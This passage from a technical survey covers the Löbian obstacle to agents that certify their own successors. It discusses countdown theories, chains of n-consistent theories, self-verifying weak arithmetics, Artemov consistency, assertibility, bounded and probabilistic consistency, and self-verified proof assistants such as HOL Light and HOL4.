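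If κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Here φ may also contain other numbers, such as the code of an act. The axioms of P are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are trivially true, so everything P proves about κ is true of 0. If κ is 1, the axioms are true as long as everything P proves about κ is true of 0, which we have just shown. The same argument then covers 2, 3 and so on.

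Suppose a greenhouse agent takes an action only after proving from P that the action will keep the plants from freezing for the next κ steps. It wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is more than 0, the agent first proves that the plants will survive the present step. The successor will then act only on a proof from P that the plants will survive κ further steps. By the axiom, such a proof implies that they will survive at least κ − 1 further steps, which makes at least κ steps including the present one.

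The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses exactly its own theory, and the successor can do the same. Since P is true for every value of κ, the plants never freeze. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because P can't prove that κ > 0 and so never proves its own soundness unconditionally.

The drawback is that the goal has to work with a countdown. Suppose the parent wants the heater to come on eventually, and requires a proof from P that it will if κ > 0. If a successor has such a proof, the parent can conclude only that the heater will come on if κ − 1 > 0, that is, if κ > 1. This is weaker than the parent's own rule requires, so it can't approve the successor on these grounds. The countdown therefore blocks reasonable delegation as well as procrastination.

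P is also no stronger than PA on ordinary arithmetic. Any model of PA becomes a model of P if κ stands for 0, so PA proves every sentence without κ that P proves. P proves that if κ > 0, then PA is consistent, but it doesn't prove outright that PA is consistent. Model polymorphism, a later relative of this method, uses models in place of numbers.

### How much trust can continue forever

Whether an endless chain exists depends on how much each theory proves about the next. A theory is *n-consistent* if it is consistent with every true Πₙ sentence, or equivalently, if every Σₙ sentence it proves is true. A Πₙ sentence has n alternating quantifiers, starting with "for every", followed by a mechanical check. For example, a Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …". A Σₙ sentence starts with "there is" instead. Goals like "the heater comes on at some point" require 1-consistency.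 The claim that a light eventually stops flashing for good is Σ₂, so it requires 2-consistency.

| What each theory proves about the next, and what is true of it | Example of a goal this covers | Can a program list an endless chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The plants never freeze | Yes |
| 1-consistent | The heater comes on at some point | Yes |
| 2-consistent | The light eventually stops flashing for good | No |
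| Sound | Any goal statable in arithmetic | No |

The "no" for 2-consistency is a theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*. Let D be the sentence "some program lists an endless chain of theories containing PA, in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent". Their proof, adapted here to PA, shows that PA + D would prove its own consistency:

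1. Assume D, and set T₀ aside. Each remaining theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 sentence, because it says that for every n there is a certain proof.
2. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this sentence.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. So T₀ and the sentence together imply D, with a chain that starts at T₁.
4. So PA + D is consistent.

PA + D is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, and since PA is true, D must be false. Armstrong and Fallenstein's theorem follows, because a theory that proves the full reflection schema for its successor also proves that the successor is 2-consistent.

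This argument doesn't apply to 1-consistency, because a 1-consistent theory may conflict with a true Π2 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh construct an endless chain for 1-consistency. Their theories include the false claim that IΣ2, a sound part of PA, proves a false Σ1 sentence. In a model of these theories, the code of that proof is a nonstandard number, so the chain can descend from it forever without reaching 0.

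Łełyk and Walsh use a version of Visser's method instead. In their chain, Tₙ contains the statement that if every Σ1 sentence with a sufficiently small proof from a certain stronger theory is true, then Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent. For each n, a program can confirm the condition by finding, for each of these sentences, a number that makes it true. If the starting theory is sound, so is every theory in the chain.

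The procrastination paradox does not rule out such a chain, although it appears to at first. Each theory trusts the next about Σ1 sentences, so Tₙ proves that some later agent will switch the heater on. Because Tₙ is 1-consistent, that statement is true. Some agent must therefore reach its length limit without finding the proof and switch the heater on itself.

The proofs that the next theory is 1-consistent must therefore become very long. Suppose their length stayed below some fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), for every n, and n determined each theory in a similarly simple way. Then "each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent" would be a Π1 sentence, and Pakhomov and Walsh's argument would rule out the chain. So for goals of the form "this eventually happens", agents can in principle keep certifying their successors forever, but the proofs eventually outgrow every such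 limit.

### Chains that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov independently asked whether there is an endless chain for 2-consistency if a program may guess the theories and revise its guesses. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) lists a question of this kind among the main open ones in the area. In December 2025, Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how a formula describes the chain:

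- The formula may say which sentences are axioms of Tₙ. Then a Π1 formula can describe an endless chain of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next 2-consistent, but no Σ1 formula can.
- The formula may instead say which program lists the axioms of Tₙ. Then a Π2 formula can describe such a chain, but no Σ2 formula can. A guess-and-revise procedure always yields a Σ2 formula, so under this description the answer to the question is no.

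In both cases, each theory has to prove that "the next theory", as the formula describes it, is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh also consider chains in which each theory is given by a program, and Tₙ only has to prove the 2-consistency of the theory given by the particular program that comes next. Even then, no Σ2 formula can describe such a chain if each theory proves that the formula picks out some program. Analogous results hold for 3-consistency and every higher level.

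None of these chains is much use to software. A parent has to write its successor's code, so it needs a program that computes the next theory. If it has only a Π1 description, it might never be able to confirm that a sentence is one of the successor's axioms. If it guesses the theory and revises its guesses, it might install a successor and only later find that it had the wrong theory.

No endless chain of any kind exists for a still stronger kind of trust, called Π¹₁-soundness. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true. A Π¹₁ sentence has the form "for every set of numbers X, …", followed by a statement of arithmetic about X. Sets can code infinite sequences of numbers, so one example is "whatever endless sequence of readings the sensor gives, the heater eventually comes on", if the readings can be arbitrarily large.

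Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories, each containing ACA₀ and having axioms that a program can list, in which every theory proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the next. Each theory therefore has an ordinal rank, which drops at every step. An agent that requires such a proof for each successor can rewrite itself only finitely many times, though it may not have to fix the number in advance. In *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, Walsh (2021) proved a similar result for theories whose axioms no program can list, using a somewhat stronger base theory and no self-referential sentences.

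This may help explain why the theories mathematicians use seem to be ordered by strength, with no infinite descending chains. Łełyk and Walsh observe that the known descending chains generally rely on self-reference or other special tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone. An agent that kept certifying successors forever would probably have to reason in theories designed for the purpose.

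## Restricted, bounded and probabilistic guarantees

In an endless chain of certified successors, each agent must use a different theory from its parent's. An agent that wants to keep the same theory must accept less than an ordinary proof of Con(S). It can reason in a weaker arithmetic, state consistency differently, rule out only short contradictions, or rely on probabilities.

### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

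Gödel's second theorem applies to theories far weaker than PA. Pavel Pudlák extended it to every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic (PA without induction) and has axioms a program can list, as Pakhomov (2019) recounts in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*. Robinson arithmetic guarantees that every number has a next one and that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Dan Willard found exceptions by giving up some of these guarantees.

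Willard's systems treat addition and multiplication as relations among three numbers, such as "x + y = z". It is then a separate question whether such a z always exists. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, describes two kinds of system that can prove their own consistency:

- Some keep the axioms that next numbers and sums always exist, but not the one for products. They prove that no *semantic tableau* proof from their axioms leads to a contradiction.
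- Others give up all three axioms. They prove that no ordinary proof from their axioms leads to a contradiction.

A tableau proof of φ assumes not-φ and breaks it into simpler parts until every case contains a contradiction. It can't use an earlier theorem as a lemma, so you can't get a proof of ψ by adding one line to proofs of φ and φ → ψ. This blocks derivability condition D2, which relies on that step. ψ still has a tableau proof, but it may be so much longer that the system can't prove that a number coding it exists.

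In the second kind of system, ordinary proofs can use lemmas, but the derivability conditions still fail. These conditions require certain longer proofs to exist, and a system that can't prove every number has a next one can't guarantee that they do.

Willard reports that these systems can prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, once addition and multiplication are written as relations. A greenhouse agent using one could therefore still prove any statement of the form "the plants never freeze" that PA proves. But the agent couldn't prove that every number has a successor, so it couldn't prove that there is always a later minute, let alone a later minute in which the plants get water.

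The systems can recover little of what they give up and still prove their own consistency. Robert Solovay combined results by Pudlák and others to show that essentially no system with the next-number axiom can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Willard showed that no natural system with all three axioms can prove its own tableau consistency.

Most of Willard's systems also assume their own consistency instead of deriving it from other axioms. They include an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the other axioms and itself. Stephen Kleene had shown how to write such a sentence, but adding it to PA produces an inconsistent theory. Willard had to prove separately that the weak systems remain consistent with it. He compares the axiom to an instinctive faith in one's own consistency. An agent with this axiom would have its designer's assurance of consistency in its code,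 but not the evidence for it, which is in Willard's proof.

### A set theory that needs no such axiom

Pakhomov found a more natural example, a weak set theory called H<ω. Its axioms state when two sets are equal, let any formula pick out a subset of a given set, and describe how sets form levels. For each natural number, it also has an axiom stating that the number exists as a set.

Any finite list of H<ω's axioms has a finite model, since it involves only finitely many numbers. A proof that every number has a next one would use only finitely many axioms, and those have a model with a largest number, so H<ω has no such proof. That is why Pudlák's version of Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to H<ω.

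The same finite models show that H<ω is consistent. Given a proof, we take a finite model of the axioms it uses. Every line of the proof is true in that model, so the last line isn't a contradiction. The model may need to be enormous compared with the code of the proof, but the theory has many more sets than numbers. For example, a universe whose only numbers are 0 to 4 has 65,536 sets. Pakhomov uses this difference in size to show that H<ω proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

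An agent that reasons in H<ω can prove that a successor using H<ω will never derive a contradiction. The theory and the certificate stay the same from one successor to the next.

The agent still can't prove that its successor's Π1 theorems are all true. Let G be a sentence that H<ω proves equivalent to "H<ω does not prove G". If H<ω proved "if H<ω proves G, then G", it would also prove G, because a proof of G would imply G and therefore that no such proof exists. H<ω could then verify by calculation that G has a proof, which would refute G, so H<ω would be inconsistent.

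PA proves that if a theory is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true, because any counterexample to such a theorem would give a proof of its negation. H<ω can't show that a number coding this proof exists. A designer who accepts ordinary arithmetic can therefore complete the argument, but an agent that reasons in H<ω can't.

Adding value axioms may also cause problems. V0 is harmless, since we can interpret "better" in each finite model so that nothing is better than anything else. V1 has no finite model, so Pakhomov's argument wouldn't cover a successor that used H<ω together with V1.

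### Consistency as a list of sentences

Another approach keeps PA but replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with a list: "0 does not code a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not code a proof of a contradiction", and so on. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that this list expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency. Con(PA) is stronger than the list because, in a nonstandard model, "every number" includes elements that don't code any real proof.

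If PA is consistent, it proves each sentence on the list by calculation. For a proof of the whole list, Artemov requires a program, called a selector, that turns any number n into a PA proof of the nth sentence. PA must also prove that the selector always works. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) points out that such a proof is a finite object that a program can check.

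When n codes a derivation from PA, Artemov's selector works as follows:

1. It calculates a limit k on the complexity of the formulas in the derivation.
2. It writes down a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. Tarski's theorem rules out an arithmetical definition of truth for all arithmetical formulas, but not for these.
3. It proves that the axioms in the derivation are true in this sense, and that each inference leads from truths to truths.
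4. It concludes that the derivation can't end in 0 = 1, which is false.

Longer derivations can contain more complex formulas, so the selector's proofs need more and more of PA's induction axioms. If one finite set of axioms were enough for all of them, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to ZF. Its selector collects the finitely many axioms a derivation uses and relies on ZF's proof that those axioms are consistent.

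Artemov concludes that PA can prove its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* agrees that an earlier version of this work vindicates Hilbert's program to some extent. Other logicians have objected that the list is too easy to prove, and that proving it doesn't achieve what a consistency proof is meant to achieve.

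The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised the first objection on a mailing list in 2019. A weak theory of arithmetic can prove "for every n, S proves that n does not code a contradiction" even when S is inconsistent. If n doesn't code a contradiction, S can prove this by calculation, and if n does code one, S proves everything, including that n doesn't. An agent that accepted every selector would therefore approve PA with the added axiom 0 = 1.

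Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck was criticising a notion the original paper had rejected. In the 2026 paper, a selector counts only if it comes from a genuine informal argument that the theory is consistent. Heck, in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Artemov's own proof is simply an informal version of the rejected notion. Requiring a genuine argument excludes the trick above, but somebody has to judge which arguments are genuine, and a program can't do that just by reading the selector.

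*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that T can prove by selector that S is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then S is consistent", a result Gadsby credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović. Some of the selectors the theorem covers don't meet Artemov's extra requirement, but that requirement can only reduce the number of successors that pass. A selector therefore gives the agent at most relative consistency, and it can't certify any successor whose theory includes T + Con(T).

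In the other objection, the logician Anton Freund (2019, *Provability of Consistency*) argues that Hilbert's program was mainly about showing that Π1 theorems are true, and that the list of sentences doesn't imply this. The greenhouse agent needs to know that its successor's Π1 theorems are true before it can rely on the successor's proofs.

For each particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ from PA, then φ". An agent can therefore accept a proof once it has one, but it could already do that by checking the proof. Before installing a successor, the agent needs a single statement covering every proof the successor might find. Löb's theorem still rules that out, so Artemov's result doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle.

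### Assertible instead of true

Weaver considers a machine that acts on verified sentences, and adds a new predicate to its language. Suppose the machine must verify a sentence A before taking some action, and its assistant, which reasons in the same theory S, reports a proof of A. The machine can then conclude that S proves A, but it can't infer A without going through the proof.

The designer could let "S proves A" license the act too. Weaver shows that this still leaves gaps:

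- The machine might prove "A is true or S proves A" without being able to prove either half.
- The act might require that every number has some property. The machine might prove that, for each n, S proves that n has the property, and still be unable to prove that every number has it.

If a consistent theory S contains PA and has axioms a program can list, it does not always allow the inference from "for every n, S proves φ(n)" to "for every n, φ(n)". Otherwise S could go from "for every n, S proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in S", which it can prove, to Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

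Weaver's predicate is "A is assertible", meaning that A has a perfect rational justification. One axiom lets us infer "A is assertible" from A. Others state that "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is, and that "every n has this property" is assertible exactly when each instance is. No axiom leads from "A is assertible" back to A. Weaver also doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

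The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, by going through a proof line by line. It also proves that its consistency is assertible. The designer can close both gaps by letting the machine act whenever it proves "A is assertible". For the first gap, A is assertible if it is true, and also if the system proves it. For the second, each instance is assertible, so the general statement is too.

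Inferring truth from assertibility would cause a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L is true, it is assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. If assertibility also implied truth, L would not be assertible. But L is equivalent to that claim, so L would also be true.

Weaver proves that if S is sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The licence is therefore safe if the designer is right that S is sound. Weaver's result also rules out the heater agents procrastinating forever. If they all left the heater off because each had proved it assertible that a later agent would switch it on, the system would have proved a false arithmetical sentence assertible.

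The agent can trust copies of itself in this way without ever weakening its theory, but it gives up a proof that acting on assertible sentences is safe. The designer, who chose the licence, makes that judgement instead.

### Contradictions within a lifetime

A successor that will run for a century can't reach a contradiction whose shortest proof takes a thousand years to write down. It may therefore be enough to prove Con_S(n), which states that no proof of a contradiction from S has n symbols or fewer.

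Con_S(n) also rules out some mistaken actions. A false proof in S that the plants never freeze, together with a written-out calculation of a freezing temperature, gives a contradiction in S. Con_S(n) rules out this contradiction if the proof and calculation are short enough. The agent can therefore rule out failures that would show up early enough, but not all failures.

Checking every string of n symbols would take exponentially many steps. A proof can be much shorter. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, describes bounds on the shortest proof of Con_T(n) from T itself:

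- Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that its length is at least n^ε, where ε is a positive number that depends on T.
- Pudlák proved that its length is at most a polynomial in n for many theories, including PA and ZF.

The upper bound uses partial definitions of truth, as Artemov's selector does. The difficult part is keeping both the definitions and the proofs about them short.

The lower bound follows from a version of Gödel's argument. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "T has no proof of this sentence with n symbols or fewer". If T had such a proof, T could also prove that the proof exists, which would refute δ and make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, any proof of δ has more than n symbols. But T can derive δ from a bounded consistency statement in relatively few steps, so the proof of that statement can't be very short either.

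The bounds are much closer for certain theories with finitely many axioms, if the proof system lets us name an object once we have proved that it exists. The shortest proof then has length between n/(log n)² and n, up to constant factors.

Suppose a successor writes a billion symbols of proof per second for a century, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols. If we ignore the constants, a parent using the same theory and working at the same speed would need between about ten days and a century to write the certificate. That might be acceptable for a short-lived successor, but a parent can't approve an extremely long run with a short proof.

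A parent with a slightly stronger theory has a much easier task. Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* shows that if the parent has Con(T) as an axiom, the length of the proof grows only with the logarithm of n, because the parent only has to substitute n into the general statement. In the example, log n is about 61.

A proof of Con_T(n) from T is also weak evidence, since an inconsistent T would prove it too. A proof from a much weaker theory would be stronger evidence, but it may be too long to be useful. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who accepts only a weak theory and cares only about proofs of feasible length. If Pudlák's conjectures are right, any proof we could show this sceptic would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

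One of these conjectures is that if T proves Con(S), then S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). If this is true, a parent could not use polynomial-length proofs to certify long runs of a successor that can prove the parent consistent. Proving the conjecture would prove P ≠ NP, and *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still treats a version of it as open.

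An agent can certify the bounded consistency of some stronger successors with short proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of PA plus slow consistency, a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still can't prove.

### Probabilities as distributions over models

An agent could instead assign probabilities to sentences. An assignment P is coherent if it gives logical truths probability 1 and contradictions probability 0, and if for all sentences φ and ψ

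P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ).

Every coherent assignment comes from a probability distribution over models, where P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a randomly chosen model. The proof is a random version of Henkin's construction. We go through a list of all sentences and accept each sentence or its negation at random, with probabilities conditioned on the sentences accepted so far.

The sentences accepted at any stage have positive probability together, so they don't contradict one another. As in Henkin's proof, the whole set is then consistent too, so it has a model by the completeness theorem. The set contains φ with probability P(φ), so a model chosen this way makes φ true with the same probability. Conversely, any distribution over models gives a coherent assignment.

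V1, for example, doesn't settle the statement "Of any two different outcomes, one is better." A coherent assignment can give this statement a probability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the weight is on models in which it is true.

A coherent assignment that gives every axiom of S probability 1 therefore exists exactly when S has a model. But if S contains PA, no program can compute such an assignment. If one could, a program could also go through the list of sentences and accept either each sentence or its negation, always choosing one with positive probability given the earlier choices. The accepted sentences would form a computable, complete and consistent extension of PA, which Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

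Coherence also doesn't determine how probable Con(S) should be. An agent certain of PA's axioms could coherently give Con(PA) a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, with the remaining probability on nonstandard models in which some element "codes" a contradiction.

Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, asked whether such an agent could also know its own probabilities. They added a symbol for P to the language and proved that, for any consistent starting theory, there is a coherent assignment with this property for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

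If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but it can't always know them exactly. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of G, a contradiction. So P(G) is 1. The agent is then certain that P(G) is less than 1 but more than 0.99, 0.999, and so on. It is wrong about P(G), but by less than any positive rational number.

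This is close to the reflection that Tarski's theorem rules out for truth. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and shows only that a suitable P exists, so it doesn't give an agent a way to calculate the probabilities. A version of the procrastination paradox also returns, because small errors can matter when they repeat forever.

### Learning that a theory is consistent

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and improves them day by day, while another program gradually lists the theorems of a theory T. Each probability is the current price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The prices must prevent any trader that chooses its trades by an efficient program from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

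In the limit, the prices form a coherent assignment and so describe a distribution over models of T. Several theorems concern consistency. Let f be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows, and suppose T is consistent:

- The probability on day n that T has no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1.
- The same is true of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if it is much stronger than T.
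- For an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability on day n that the nth theory is consistent approaches 0.

To see why the first theorem holds, suppose the price of "T has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" were below 99 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on each of those days. Every one of these sentences is true and can be confirmed by a long enough calculation, so each share eventually earns at least a cent. The trader could reinvest as the shares pay out and make unlimited profits.

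The function f can grow so fast that nobody could check f(n) symbols by day n. Friedman's lower bound implies that a proof from T would also be impossibly long. The program still reaches high confidence because it has learned that sentences of this kind keep turning out to be true. The third theorem works similarly. Given a family of inconsistent theories, the program can learn to treat the latest one as probably inconsistent before finding its contradiction.

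With probabilities, an agent can assess successors stronger than itself, which it can't do by proving their consistency in its own theory. But it has no guarantee that the probabilities are accurate on a particular day. The theorems don't specify how long they take to become accurate, so on the day of the rewrite, the agent could be confident in a theory with a contradiction just beyond what it has checked. The program in the paper is also far too slow to use.

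If T contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem, the probability of the full sentence Con(T) stays below 1 even in the limit. If the price of not-Con(T) fell to zero, a trader could buy more and more shares in it while spending no more than a dollar in total. Since T doesn't prove Con(T), it never rules out not-Con(T), so the possible value of those shares would grow without limit. This counts as unlimited profit under the paper's definition.

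The completeness theorem also shows this, since it implies that T with the added axiom "T is inconsistent" has models. These models are all nonstandard, and the limiting distribution gives them some weight. The probability of a contradiction within any fixed number of symbols still falls to 0, so a successor with a finite lifetime can ignore the remaining probability that T is inconsistent. Adding Con(T) as an axiom would make the program assign probability 1 to T's consistency, but the same argument would then apply to the consistency of the enlarged theory.

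Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the program learns to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, the probability it now gives a sentence, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 95%, is at least about 95%. This is a probabilistic substitute for reflection, but it applies to later stages of the same program, and a redesigned successor might not deserve the same trust.

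### Expected value instead of proof

An agent that acts on expected value can defer to its successor without proving that the successor's conclusions are true. Suppose the greenhouse agent can either choose now between opening and closing the vents, or let its successor choose tomorrow with better information. Suppose also that, given either choice by the successor, the agent expects the chosen act to be at least as good as the alternative. Then letting the successor choose has at least as high an expected value as settling on either act now.

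This argument needs no consistency proof, but assumes the agent already trusts its successor's judgement. Such trust is easier to justify for perfect reasoners. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that an agent makes no harmful changes to itself if it predicts their effects correctly and judges them by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents with the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that this does not hold for agents that make small errors, whose performance can get exponentially worse over time.

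An agent that discounts the future and tolerates small errors could accept a rewrite that causes a large loss later. For example, if it tolerates errors of 1 unit and values each step at 90% of the one before, it could accept a loss of about 194 units fifty steps from now, because that counts as a loss of only 1 unit today.

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that learn from data and accept changes to themselves because they raise expected performance. Such a change may also let the agent fit more complicated patterns. If this capacity can grow without limit, a series of changes that each look beneficial can leave the agent unable to learn tasks it could learn before. Guarantees that apply whatever the data look like survive if and only if the capacity the agent can reach has a fixed limit.

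Wang and colleagues therefore propose checking, before each change, whether it improves performance and keeps capacity within a limit. This protects the agent's ability to learn from examples, but it doesn't show that the successor's value axioms have a model or that the performance measure reflects what the designer wants.

The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues, estimates the long-term value of a rewrite from experience. It keeps a family tree of coding agents that modify their own code and rates each agent by how well its descendants do on programming tests. An agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true rating would be enough to reproduce the choices of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. In practice the system can only estimate this rating from the descendants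 it has tested, so a successor can rate highly even if it would behave badly on tasks unlike those tests.

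## Software that checks its own logic or its own replacement

An agent that acts on proofs depends on the program that checks them. A faulty checker can do as much damage as contradictory axioms, because once it accepts a proof of 0 = 0′, it will accept a proof of anything. Developers of several proof assistants have therefore tried to verify their own systems.

Most of these systems have a kernel, a small part of the program that every proof has to pass. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, separate three questions about such a system:

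- Is its logic consistent, and do its rules lead only from truths to truths?
- Does the kernel's source code follow those rules?
- Does the computer run that code correctly?

Gödel's second theorem restricts only the answer to the first question. The other two are ordinary, if difficult, problems of software verification.

### HOL Light checked in HOL Light

HOL Light, one of the proof assistants for higher-order logic (HOL), has a kernel of about 400 lines. In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel. If HOL is consistent, it can't prove Con(HOL), so Harrison proved two results close to it:

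- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom proves that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs build a model. HOL sorts objects into types, starting with truth values and "individuals", and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. Without the axiom of infinity, one individual is enough. Every type is then finite, so any infinite set is large enough to hold them all, and full HOL can prove that an infinite set exists.

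Under the axiom of infinity, there are infinitely many individuals. A model then needs room for the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on, each collection larger than the last. HOL can't prove that any one set is large enough for all of them, so Harrison adds an axiom that some set is larger than the set of natural numbers and larger than the collection of subsets of any set smaller than itself. ZF proves that such a set exists, so the axiom is not controversial.

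Harrison then proved that HOL's ten rules preserve truth in the model, so HOL is consistent.

The first result covers a weaker logic than the one people use, but it is still useful evidence. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables. For example, a function might take a truth value x, ignore it, and return a different variable that is also named x but has an unspecified type. If a user sets that type to "truth value" and the program doesn't rename either variable, it treats the two as the same, and the function returns its input. Such a bug leads to a contradiction even without the axiom of infinity, so the first proof is enough to rule it out.

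A bug could also have let HOL Light accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would show up in exactly this proof. Isabelle/HOL, whose code is organised quite differently, can also recheck proofs from HOL Light.

The verification left out HOL's rules for defining new constants and types, and it relied on a simplified description of OCaml, the kernel's programming language. The description omitted, for instance, that OCaml programs could alter text strings in place, which weakened the protection of the kernel's data.

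### Adding definitions and running code

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues used HOL4 to fill the first gap. They proved, without adding an axiom to HOL, that HOL is consistent if some relation satisfies Zermelo's axioms for set membership, including infinity. They could drop this condition for HOL without infinity, because HOL can code finite sets as numbers, much as Ackermann did.

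They also distinguish the claim that the rules are correct, meaning that every theorem is true in every model of the axioms, from the claim that the axioms have a model. HOL can prove the first claim about its own rules, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this. Only the second claim needs the condition about an infinite set. An agent may likewise be able to verify its successor's rules of inference even when it can't prove that the successor's axioms have a model.

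Definitions are safe because each one comes with a proof. To define a new type, the user must prove that it has at least one member. To introduce a new constant with some property, the user must supply an existing object that has the property. Any model of the old theory can then interpret the new symbol too.

A designer can use this to introduce value axioms, by specifying ≻ with the three axioms of V1 and supplying "greater" as an example that satisfies them. The resulting theory is consistent if the old one is. It contains only the three axioms about ≻, not the fact that "greater" was the example. HOL also lets users assert an axiom without an example, but the theorem doesn't cover axioms added that way.

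Kumar and colleagues then wrote the kernel's functions in HOL4 and proved that each one produces only theorems that HOL's rules allow. A program translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a formally defined meaning, and proved each translation correct. The proof still relies on HOL4, which nobody had verified, though other programs can check proofs exported from it. They left running the whole proof inside the verified kernel as a later goal.

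### From "HOL proves it" to "it is true"

A consistency proof doesn't allow an agent to accept φ because its successor has proved φ. In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, obtained that stronger result by assuming the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. A set has this size if three conditions hold:

- It is uncountable.
- Any smaller set has fewer subsets than it has members.
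- Combining fewer sets than it has members, each smaller than it, always gives a smaller set.

Their method keeps two copies of HOL apart. Outer HOL is the logic they reason in, and inner HOL is a formal description of HOL inside it. The argument for a sentence φ has four steps:

1. The inaccessible cardinal provides enough room for a model of inner HOL.
2. In this model, each symbol in φ has the same meaning as in outer HOL. For example, the inner symbol for "next number" stands for a copy of the outer next-number function.
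3. So φ is true in the model exactly when φ is true. A program proves this for each φ, working from its smallest parts upwards.
4. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL, including this one. So φ is true.

The arithmetised completeness theorem lacked the second step, since the meaning of "better" in its model depends on the order in which sentences are listed. Here the model copies the meanings the words already have. The copy can't include the large set that holds the model, so φ must not mention that set.

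Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the two copies of HOL use different assumptions. Outer HOL assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists, and the proof of φ in inner HOL is not allowed to use that assumption. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor that also relies on the cardinal.

### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method to a system that replaces itself repeatedly. Their example is an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. One proof about the part that approves updates would be enough if updates could never change that part. But if they can change it, each version has to trust the proofs that its successors will accept.

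The solution uses two statements about a number t:

- L(t) says, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before.
- Safe(t, v) says that version v, and any versions that it permits, behave safely through t updates.

The starting version, v₀, installs a new version v only if it has a HOL proof of this sentence: for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v). The designers can verify v₀ as follows:

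1. They check directly that v₀ behaves safely until its first update. This gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. Now they assume L(t + 1) and suppose that v₀ installs v. Then HOL proves that for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).
3. The largest of the t + 1 cardinals has room for a model of HOL that contains the other t. L(t) is true in this model, so Safe(t, v) is too.
4. The model gives "Safe" its actual meaning, so Safe(t, v) is really true.
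5. So v₀ is safe until the update, and v is safe through t more. This gives Safe(t + 1, v₀).

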